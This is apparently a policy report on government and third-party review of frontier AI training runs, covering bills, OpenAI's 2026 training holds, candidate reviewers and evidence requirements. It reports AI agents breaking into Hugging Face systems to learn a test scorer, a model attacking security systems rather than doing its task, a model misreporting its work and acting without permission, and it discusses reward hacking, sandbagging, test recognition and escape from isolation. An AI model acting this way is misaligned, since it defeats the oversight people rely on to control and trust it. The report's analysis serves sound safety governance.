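The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would begin with a pause. The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a model above 10^25 operations, or release one that wasn't already public, until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules. Congress could therefore prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to fund the department. After the pause, developers would need authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A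 new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorisation and forfeit assets, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that the department would have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure, including their data centres. It could use that access to look for undeclared runs.

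The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers developers as soon as they start a training run above 10^26 operations, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. But the text introduced in the U.S. Senate bans deploying a model without complying with the evaluation programme, so a developer could finish training, and perhaps use the model internally, before the ban had any effect.

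The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally, but not how they decide whether to train one. Its standard for the largest developers is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, says that basic transparency and incident-reporting duties would start on the day a developer crossed the compute threshold, even if it had no revenue. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so the bill would gradually stop covering dangerous capabilities that came to require less compute. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

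Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would let the federal government block dangerous releases. Yeni Şafak quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who found the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The university laboratory's protein-design model, at 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall below every compute trigger in the table. Only ControlAI's separate data-centre licence, which the supercomputing centre would have to get, would probably affect the project.

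None of the three bills has become law. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House sent it to committee in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee in November. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The incoming Democratic majority may be more receptive, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause on advanced AI development to top its agenda. But Wilkins notes that moderate Democrats might not support the Sanders–Casar bill. President Trump, who could veto any of these bills, has resisted calls for more oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

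### OpenAI's holds in August 2026

Without a licensing law, a developer decides for itself whether to stop a run. OpenAI made such a decision in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had also said on 7 August that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model called Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

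On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer while it used smaller training runs and tests to check its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved as intended.

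OpenAI held back its biggest run while smaller ones continued, which makes this an unusually close real example of compute gating. But an incident and a capability test triggered the hold, and OpenAI published no FLOP figure for the run. A rule that counted only pre-training compute, as Heim and Koessler recommend, would not have counted that run.

OpenAI made the decision itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither the August post nor OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, named the person or committee that ordered the hold or approved the restart.

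The August post did describe the safeguards OpenAI required. They included stronger isolation for software that ran model-written code, and network controls to keep a single breach from opening a route to the internet. OpenAI also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. If the monitoring system reported a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the inference compute it covered.

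OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. In the August post, OpenAI had asked for more evidence of alignment before the large run went ahead, but it did not say in either post how much would be enough.

Outsiders could read OpenAI's account and some of its test results. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts instead of solving its assigned task, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and the large run was meant to produce later versions of Astra, not the one tested. Outsiders could not confirm from the posts whether the run had stopped, how large it was or whether the new controls worked. In August OpenAI said it intended to involve external organisations. The September post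 mentioned outside testers who looked for ways around Astra's safeguards, but it did not report that anyone outside OpenAI had approved the restart.

OpenAI said the changes had caused great cost and delays. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimate that the compute used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost $4 million to $15 million, not counting the cost of delaying the runs. Axios reported that Anthropic, by contrast, saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Both companies were preparing to go public, so either one risked falling behind at an expensive time if it paused alone.

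### The case for binding approval, and foreign competition

Binding approval would remove that disadvantage among domestic companies, since competitors would have to meet the same requirements. It would also stop a developer from ending a hold as soon as its own managers were satisfied. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to halt or delay work that outpaced their safeguards, but that none has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. That criticism is unfair to OpenAI, which had paused training the month before, but OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them.

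Commercial commitments may also make voluntary pauses less likely. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. The article argues that fines and compensation cannot remedy a catastrophe, so government must be able to refuse permission beforehand.

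The strongest argument for review before training is that a model can do damage before its release. OpenAI acknowledges that unauthorised actions by a model are also a danger during internal development, and the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test. A licence required only for release would have come too late to prevent the break-in, and a training licence would have helped only if its conditions also covered testing.

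Belfield argues that the burden would be small because companies already plan large runs carefully and assess their risks. He concedes that people often discover a model's capabilities only after training it. An authority that refused a run would therefore be relying on a prediction, and could block a model that would have been harmless.

Opponents' main objection is that if American developers have to wait for approval, developers in countries that don't require it could catch up and go on to build the most capable models. The United States would then have given up its lead without making the world safer. This risk grows with the length of the wait. A developer six months ahead of its foreign rivals would keep most of its lead through a four-week review, especially if the review happened while it was still preparing the run. It could lose the whole lead during a pause with no fixed end,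 so the objection is much stronger against the Sanders–Casar bill than against Belfield's scheme.

Sanders and Casar reply in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the United States should seek international agreements, work with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Sanders's data-centre bill would also restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Belfield proposes a formal version of this restriction, in which an international agency would certify each country's rules and only certified countries could import advanced chips. He thinks this is feasible because one to three companies control many steps in making AI chips, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the goods covered by international controls on nuclear exports.

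Chip controls give the United States and its allies a lot of influence over countries that depend on imports. They give less influence over China, which already faces restrictions on the best American chips, though China might accept some oversight in return for better access. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would start whether or not other countries had agreed to one, so American developers could be bound long before their foreign competitors. Belfield also says the case for his scheme would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made large concentrations of chips less important.

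Approval could even help protect a lead if it required better security. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a developer could probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. A foreign competitor that can steal finished models doesn't need to train its own, and faster training in the United States would improve the models it could steal.

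## Who would carry out the review

When OpenAI held back its largest training run in August 2026, it set the conditions for restarting and decided for itself that it had met them. An outside reviewer would need enough knowledge to recognise a dangerous project and enough power to deny it compute, and few existing bodies have both.

### Five candidates

| Reviewer | What it can see | Expertise | Whom it answers to | Can it withhold compute? |
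|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation panel | The proposal and performance data | The science and efficient computing | The funder | Yes, before the award, if the funder follows its advice |
| Ethics board | The applicant's own account of the risks | Ethics, social science and some technical fields | A university or funder | Only if the funder makes its review a condition |
| Compute provider | The customer's identity, its chips and how it uses them | Hardware, security and customer screening | Its owners, or the state for a public centre | Yes, before and during the project |
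| Government body | Whatever the law lets it demand, and sometimes secret intelligence | Depends on whom it hires | Ministers, legislators and courts | Only if the law gives it the power |
| Accredited outside auditor | Whatever a contract or law makes the developer show | Testing and auditing AI systems | Its client and its accrediting body | Only if a rule makes its approval a condition |

The university laboratory that wants a million GPU-hours for a protein-design model would get a different review from each of the five reviewers. An allocation panel could tell whether the project needs that much compute, but might not include anyone who knows what makes a protein toxic. The provider could stop the job within minutes, but its usage records would look much the same whether the model designed toxins or medicines. An auditor could test the laboratory's previous model for dangerous abilities,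 but would have no control over the supercomputer. A government body might know which toxins hostile groups are trying to make, and only it could bind a company with its own data centre.

A merit panel's lack of specialists is probably the easiest gap to fill. In a submission to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford's AI institute and scholars who run an ethics review at the university suggested that adding one or two specialists to an existing panel may take less time than setting up a separate process (Stanford HAI, 2024). The funder would still have to keep the specialists' verdict separate from the scientific score.

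### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The scholars were drawing on their own scheme, the Ethics and Society Review, which is the closest tested precedent for compute gating, though it withholds money instead of compute. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) explains that most research reviews don't cover risks to society. A university's usual ethics board, for example, mainly protects the people who take part in a study. Stanford therefore set up the new review in 2020, and researchers had to complete it before HAI would release their grant funds.

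Applicants write a statement that describes what could go wrong, who might suffer and what they will do about it. A template prompts them with questions, such as whose interests the project leaves out. Panellists from several disciplines then comment on the proposed safeguards, ask for missing details and raise further risks. The team revises its research design and commitments in response. If the panel concludes that no feasible safeguard would be enough, it tries to explain its reasons to the team and then informs the funder, which controls the money.

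In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, dual use, and whether the data represented everyone the project would affect. When Bernstein and colleagues surveyed and interviewed participants, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to submit future projects to it. Participants also wanted more help thinking through ethical questions. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Bernstein said he had expected complaints about red tape.

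These answers are good evidence that researchers will tolerate a review before funding and that many find it useful, but much weaker evidence that the projects became safer. A researcher could truthfully report that the review had an influence after adding one paragraph about bias or making a change the team was already considering. The survey did not compare these projects with similar ones that skipped the review, and an improved plan may not change what happens in the laboratory two years later. Willingness to submit again is also hard to interpret when submitting is required to get a grant.

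A better test would compare projects before and after review. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) does this with conference papers, following those that reviewers flagged on ethical grounds through later resubmissions. It notes that earlier studies of ethics review at AI conferences looked at single rounds and didn't examine whether the reviews shaped the research. To test a compute review this way, assessors who didn't know which version came first could score each project's safety plan from before and after the review, and someone could check later whether the team had kept its promises.

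By November 2024 the Stanford review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million in funding. Stanford HAI reports that reviewers identified bias as a risk in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. This account comes from the people who run the scheme, so it isn't an independent evaluation. The percentages also don't measure whether any of these risks were reduced. They do show that reviewers with a broad remit will often raise misuse, even when most of their other concerns are about fairness.

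One of the projects closely resembles the protein-design case. Researchers wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals would be toxic, and while filling in the template they realised that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged them to do more. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel. The people who ran the review later developed a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

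The review succeeded in making the researchers notice a serious danger before they received the money, but the panel had no ready standard for deciding what would make the tool safe enough. It also relied on the applicants' cooperation, since a team determined to get its compute could have written the same promises and done nothing more.

The number of proposals a panel can review is another limit. David Magnus, one of the founders, called scaling up the biggest challenge and contrasted a larger scheme with reviewing 35 or 40 proposals. However, UKRI's open access call for public computing could fund at most 40 projects of 200,000 GPU-hours or more, so a panel with Stanford's capacity could review all the provisional winners of that size.

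The EU's Horizon 2020 research programme reviewed the ethics of large numbers of proposals in stages. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, the review covered every proposal in line for funding and usually followed the scientific evaluation. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues. For European Research Council grants, staff first checked whether proposals with no obvious issues needed full screening. Two or more outside experts did the screening, and only serious or complex cases went on to a deeper assessment. Reviews of compute requests could follow the same order, but a project might never reach the experts if the applicant left a danger off the checklist. Sending them every project above a certain amount of compute would be safer.

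### Who could do the technical work

An ethics board can ask a developer to test for dangerous abilities, but it needs competent people to run the tests or check the results. Some of these people work for governments, at Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test advanced models, usually with the developers' cooperation. Both could advise whoever decides if a developer gets more compute, but neither licenses training runs, so a worrying test result doesn't by itself stop the developer from getting it.

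Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) as the first US state law to require independent safety audits of developers of the most advanced models. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Starting in 2028, developers of such models with revenue above $500 million must hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. According to Latham & Watkins, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

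The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for California legislators, the auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the auditor's methods and disclose its staff's conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.

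However, the audit mostly tests whether a company follows its own published safety framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass more easily than one that fell slightly short of a strict framework. Timing is an even bigger problem if the audit is meant to control access to more compute. A developer could start and finish several large runs between annual audits, and the audit requirement doesn't make it wait for the auditor.

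California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, requires the state to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that an AI developer needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must keep records for ten years and report any important evidence they couldn't obtain, and the state may remove an auditor that breaks the rules.

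Registration doesn't accredit an auditor, though. An auditor must describe its services and procedures and list any certifications it holds, but it doesn't have to pass an examination. The registry must state that California doesn't endorse the auditors listed. The law also doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, either before training or after.

A companion law, SB 813, comes closer to accreditation. It provides for "independent verification organizations" that must show expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. The framework is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. CalMatters reports that the state has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating these organisations. A compute provider could choose to accept only these organisations'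 assessments, which would make a voluntary assessment one of its conditions for access to more compute.

The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would go further than either California law. It would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verification organisation to audit them twice a year. The licensing body could discipline poor auditors and refer serious findings to the attorney general. However, the audits would take place during development, and developers wouldn't need one before starting a particular run.

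Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company. These evaluators could learn about a large run while staff were still planning it, which gives them a considerable advantage over an annual auditor. But the pledges are voluntary, and they would create a compute gate only if the companies also agreed not to start certain runs without the evaluators' approval.

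Few people may be qualified to fill these roles. Business groups that opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also thought that California lacked a robust framework for deciding who could audit and by what standards. If access to more compute required approval from an accredited auditor before there were enough auditors, the compute would go to whoever could book one first.

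### Conflicts of interest

Cloud companies would have the most obvious conflict of interest as reviewers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent chips to AI developers and also build their own AI models. If Google had to judge whether a rival's training run was safe, it could learn about the rival's plans and delay a competing product, so even an honest refusal would look suspicious.

A provider may also be too lenient. At $1.80 per GPU-hour, a customer that rents 10,000 H100s for a year pays about $158 million, and it can move to another cloud company if the first one's review is too demanding. Amazon and Google also hold stakes in Anthropic, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, so each could profit from approving its partner's run through both the rental fees and its stake.

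Separating the provider's reviewers from its sales staff and its own AI laboratory would help, but they would all still work for the same company. Giving the provider as little discretion as possible would be safer. The provider would measure the order, check who the customer is and apply a published threshold, but someone else would decide whether it held or released the compute. The same threshold would apply to the provider's own laboratory.

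Auditors have a milder conflict of interest when the developer chooses and pays them, as in Illinois. An auditor that wants another contract has a reason to understate a serious failing. California bars auditors from assessing systems they helped to build and from having financial or business ties that would impair their judgement, though they can accept a reasonable fee. Individual auditors can't work on an audit if they held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months.

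The California law is weaker on what auditors can do after an audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped them from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months. The final law only stops them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could finish a favourable report and apply to the company days later.

A reviewer can depend on a developer even when the developer pays it no fee. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the part OpenAI's agents played in the Hugging Face attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free, and a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. METR's conclusion may still be right, but a developer that can withhold the investigator's main tool has some influence over how thorough the investigation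 can be. A model from the same family might also share the faults the investigators were looking for.

In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic suggested paying evaluators through government funding or a shared pool, so that none depends on a single developer. A compute gate could raise the money through a fee on compute. For example, if the provider added 3% to the bill for a run of 7 million GPU-hours at $1.80 an hour, the fee would raise roughly $380,000, about as much as METR's credits were worth. The authority would hold the money and assign the auditor, and the developer could object only to a genuine conflict of interest.

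Public bodies aren't neutral either. Britain's Sovereign AI programme exists to help start-ups grow, so it would be reviewing companies it wants to see succeed. University ethics boards review their own colleagues' research. A safety reviewer should at least not be judged by how many projects go ahead.

### Trade secrets

A reviewer who sees a full training plan learns things a competitor would like to know, including the model's design, size and training data. Developers would have good reason to share less with an auditor who also worked for a rival, and far less with a cloud company that was itself a rival.

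Anthropic's June proposal, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces in part, would give an independent evaluator the developer's unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The evaluator couldn't copy, keep or disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but it could generally publish anything else, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. It would also judge whether the developer's redactions to the public report were justified.

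This arrangement is sensible because it protects the design of the model without letting the developer suppress an unfavourable conclusion. A run's total FLOP gives some indication of the model's size, so for a compute gate the rules would have to be changed to let the evaluator give the authority the exact figure, even if the public never saw it.

Illinois similarly lets the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency read the full audit report, while the public gets a high-level summary. California's law is less developed on confidentiality. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have banned auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, but the final text omits the ban. It lets auditors keep trade secrets in their own procedures out of the registry, but developers would probably have to protect their trade secrets through contracts.

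### Dividing the work

Since no single candidate has the right knowledge, power and incentives, the safest arrangement would probably split the review between several bodies.

| Task | Who does it | What it sees | What it sends to the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check identity and usage | Compute provider | Owners, chips, rental dates and usage records | The customer's identity, the total compute and anything that doesn't match |
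| Assess safety | Auditor assigned by the authority | The unredacted plan, test results and earlier models | Whether the project meets the requirement, on what conditions, and where the evidence is thin |
| Decide | Public authority | Both reports, and the underlying material if it needs it | Not applicable: it tells the provider to release, limit or withhold the compute |

For the protein-design laboratory, the supercomputing centre would confirm who the applicants were and convert their million GPU-hours to FLOP. The authority would then assign an auditor who knew biology, and who would have no say over who else got time on the machine. The auditor might find that the laboratory's earlier model could redesign known toxins, but that the new project would be acceptable if the team removed certain training data and kept the finished model on a secure server. The authority could approve the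 project on those terms, and the centre would release the compute without ever needing to see the biological details.

Stanford's review already separates advice from control of the money. A compute gate would add an assessor with technical skills and a decision-maker who answers to the public. A public authority must also be able to explain a refusal, whereas a cloud company can usually avoid explaining one by saying it has no chips available.

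A drawback of this division is that each body might assume another had caught a problem. If the centre noticed that the laboratory was training a different model from the one it had described, it might treat this as a technical matter, while the auditor continued to rely on the original plan. The centre would therefore have to report such a change to the authority, which would have to send it back to the auditor.

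An authority with few experts could also approve whatever the auditor recommended. The California Chamber of Commerce raised a related objection to an earlier version of SB 813, which would have created a seven-member commission to set standards. The Chamber argued that no seven people could know enough about every field that uses AI. A small compute authority would have the same problem. It could assign auditors by field, but it would still need enough technical staff of its own to recognise a poor report. For the largest projects, it could ask a government testing institute for a second opinion.

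The arrangement has a larger gap when a developer owns its compute, because the provider and the applicant are then the same company. Someone else would have to measure usage, perhaps auditors who receive the continuous data-centre reports that Belfield suggested. Nobody outside the company could withhold the chips, so the authority would need legal penalties strong enough to deter the company from ignoring a refusal.

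Dividing the review among several bodies would be easiest to try in public computing. In Britain, the universities that host the national supercomputers could measure usage, and UKRI could decide on the largest awards after an outside safety assessor had reported.

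## What evidence developers would supply

Developers would submit an application with ten parts: identity and ownership, purpose, compute, training plan, expected capabilities, tests of the previous model, safeguards, security, incident record, and conditions for stopping. Some of these parts draw on Heim and Anderljung's 2022 tiers and on the risk assessment that Belfield proposed for the largest training runs, which might include comments from independent assessors. Others draw on what computing centres already ask applicants.

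Before training begins, a reviewer can check fairly well who is applying and how much compute they want, but will find it much harder to check what the model will be able to do, because the model doesn't exist yet.

### Identity, purpose, compute and training plan

Developers would supply details of their identity and ownership as evidence that a known organisation will control the compute and answer for its use. A reviewer can compare these details with company records and restriction lists, and confirm that the person applying works where they say they do. Because these checks don't establish who will end up with the model, the applicant should also list every organisation that will receive a copy, including partners who plan to train it further.

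The statement of purpose supports the claim that the developer has a legitimate reason to build this model. A reviewer can compare the statement with the data. A laboratory that wants to design industrial enzymes, for example, has no obvious need for a large collection of toxins. Because even an honest statement can't rule out other uses, applicants could also describe the worst thing a stranger could do with the model.

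The compute estimate supports the claim that the request fits the planned model and belongs in the right tier. There are two ways to calculate it. The chips give one total: 1.4 million GPU-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation yield about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The design of the model gives another. For the designs behind most language models, which also suit proteins, a standard approximation is

FLOP = 6 × parameters × data

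The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and the data is counted in pieces, such as parts of words or amino acids. For each piece, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion pieces of data therefore needs about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the request. If the laboratory described a model half that size trained on the same data, half the compute would be unexplained. It might be for failed experiments or for a second model that the application didn't mention.

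The two totals can match even if they leave out an existing model or compute from another centre, so the applicant would have to declare any such model or compute. A reviewer could ask the other centre to confirm how much compute it supplied.

The training plan supports the claim that training won't teach the model dangerous knowledge or reward bad behaviour. It would list the data and the stages of training. For reinforcement learning, it would describe the tasks and the graders, which are programs that score the model's attempts. A model can learn to get high scores by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes precautions that OpenAI recommended in September 2026, including reviews of the data by people and AI agents, and graders that penalise cheating.

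OpenAI also recommends that automated graders never see the model's written reasoning. If a grader punished a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing down the plan, and its reasoning would become useless as evidence. A reviewer could inspect the graders and a random sample of the tasks. However, a sample can miss a rare flaw, and the developer may replace many of the tasks after training starts.

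### What scaling laws can predict

To support a claim about expected capabilities, a developer has to make a forecast. Scaling laws are good at forecasting training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of data. A common form is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Researchers estimate E and the constants A and α from smaller runs. With three unknowns, they need at least three pilot runs, and preferably more.

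Suppose a laboratory's largest pilot uses 14,000 GPU-hours, which is 1% of a 1.4-million-hour request, and reaches a loss of 2.1. If a fit to all the pilots gives E = 1.7 and α = 0.15, the pilot's loss is 0.4 above E. The full run uses 100 times as much compute, which would multiply that 0.4 by 100^(−0.15), or about a half, for a predicted loss of 1.9. A reviewer can repeat this calculation from the pilot records.

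The forecast describes average performance, but a safety reviewer cares about particular abilities, and the average loss reveals little about those. If one in a thousand pieces of the data is about toxins, the model's loss on them could fall by a full point, an enormous improvement, and the average would fall by only 0.001, a change too small for any forecast to show.

Long tasks cause a different problem, because steady improvement on each step can look like a sudden new ability. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed in about 60% of attempts. A developer who measured only completed tasks in small models would have had almost no warning of the jump.

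A reviewer could use Zhang and colleagues' estimates of the best scores at each level of compute to set a realistic upper limit for a common benchmark, but couldn't infer from a limit on general benchmark scores how well a model could design toxins.

OpenAI nevertheless wants to base capability limits on a measure closely related to loss. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to exceed an agreed limit, based on perplexity combined with other tests. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the laboratory's forecast corresponds to a fall in perplexity from 8.2 to 6.7. Perplexity is convenient for a review before training because developers can predict it.

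OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious because developers often use reinforcement learning to produce those gains. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures because they come from the company's internal code. A reviewer could avoid relying on such figures by testing every applicant's existing model on the same secret set of texts, but the scores still wouldn't reflect the gains from reasoning.

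### Tests of earlier models, pilots and checkpoints

Tests of the previous model support the claim that the developer understands what it is about to scale up. A reviewer can repeat these tests because the model already exists. The tests are most informative when the new model will use a similar design, similar data and only moderately more compute.

Even then, a good result may not carry over to the next model. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried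 to use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

A reviewer who had approved GPT-6.1 Astra's training because its predecessor did well would have been wrong on both points. OpenAI found the problems only by testing the new model. The company hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model, and its application for that run would have to explain what went wrong and what it will change.

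Tests of a predecessor are better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. If the old model can design toxins, the new one probably can too, unless the developer removes the relevant data. But the extra compute may give the new model this ability even if the old one lacks it.

Small pilot runs, like those OpenAI used during its August hold, add evidence about the new method. A pilot can reveal a faulty grader or a badly filtered dataset using little compute. It is less likely to reveal an ability that appears only in large models, so a reviewer should look at the trend across several pilots. Suppose runs of 140, 1,400 and 14,000 GPU-hours score 2%, 4% and 8% on a test of toxin design. If the score keeps doubling with each tenfold increase in compute, the full run of 1.4 million GPU-hours will score 32%, so the reviewer should not approve it just because the largest pilot scored only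 8%. If all three pilots scored zero, the reviewer would have no trend to extend and would know much less about the full run.

Developers also save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Checkpoints from an earlier run can show when an unwanted behavior or dangerous ability appeared. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI also recommends that, after a safety analysis, staff have checkpoints attack the systems meant to contain the model and then repair the weaknesses this reveals. Checkpoints from the new run would be the best evidence about the final model, but a developer can't produce them until it has received some of the compute.

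### Tests that models recognise, and faulty benchmarks

An unsafe model may pass a test because it recognises the test and behaves differently from how it would in real use. OpenAI's September recommendations call for developers to track test recognition and set thresholds at which it blocks progress. Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 tests but writes in 400 of them that it is probably being tested. Those 400 are weak evidence about real use. The other 600 are better evidence, but the model may have recognised some of those tests without writing that it did. An application should report the two groups separately.

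A model can also attack the test. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. A high score on a test that the model had attacked would not be evidence of ability or good behaviour.

A model may sandbag, meaning that it deliberately performs below its ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging among the risks for which the company was still developing tests. If a model can hide its ability to design toxins, a low score doesn't support a developer's claim that the model lacks that ability.

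Benchmarks contain ordinary errors too. OpenAI recommended that developers stop relying on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, because it had flawed tests and some of its problems had leaked into training data. In OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had test cases that rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems make a model look more capable than it is, but a safety reviewer should worry more about the rejected solutions, because the same fault in a test of dangerous abilities could make a dangerous model look harmless.

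Tests may be too short or too unlike real work to reveal some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on problems for long periods. When OpenAI's staff began to use it, they saw kinds of failure that the existing tests hadn't captured, and the company suspended access. OpenAI then built new tests from those failures and found that models which improved on them also behaved more safely in real use. It concluded that tests should match the kind and length of task a model will face. A reviewer could compare a developer's tests with the work it plans to give the model. If the longest test takes an hour and the developer plans to let the model work for a week, the results provide little evidence of how it will behave in the later days.

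### Safeguards, security, incidents and stopping

The safeguards section supports the claim that a dangerous ability won't lead to harm. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it uses several layers of protection and relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

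A reviewer can test safeguards by trying to get past them, but the results may mislead if the developer assumes that each layer of safeguards fails independently. If three layers each stop 99% of harmful actions and fail independently, only one action in a million gets through all three. But a single mistake in the network settings could disable two of them at once, and one in a hundred would then get through. The developer should name the faults that could affect several layers together.

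The security section contains two claims: that outsiders can't steal the model, and that the model can't reach systems it isn't supposed to use. OpenAI tests the second by having teams of its strongest models try to escape their isolation. Outside testing is still necessary. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October 2026 after adding safeguards, and three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system (Singh, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

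A university that uses a national supercomputer can't answer most questions about the security of the building or the network. The computing centre would have to answer those questions in the application, and it could reuse its answers for every project. The university would explain who can copy the model and where it will store the copies.

An incident record is evidence that the developer notices and corrects problems. It should cover past accidents, attempted breaches and the changes that followed. The original logs matter because later accounts can get even basic facts wrong. Singh says the internet-access incident that led OpenAI to halt training happened on 2 September, but IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives 20 September and says the halt lasted 11 days. The later date fits an 11-day halt, since training restarted on 1 October.

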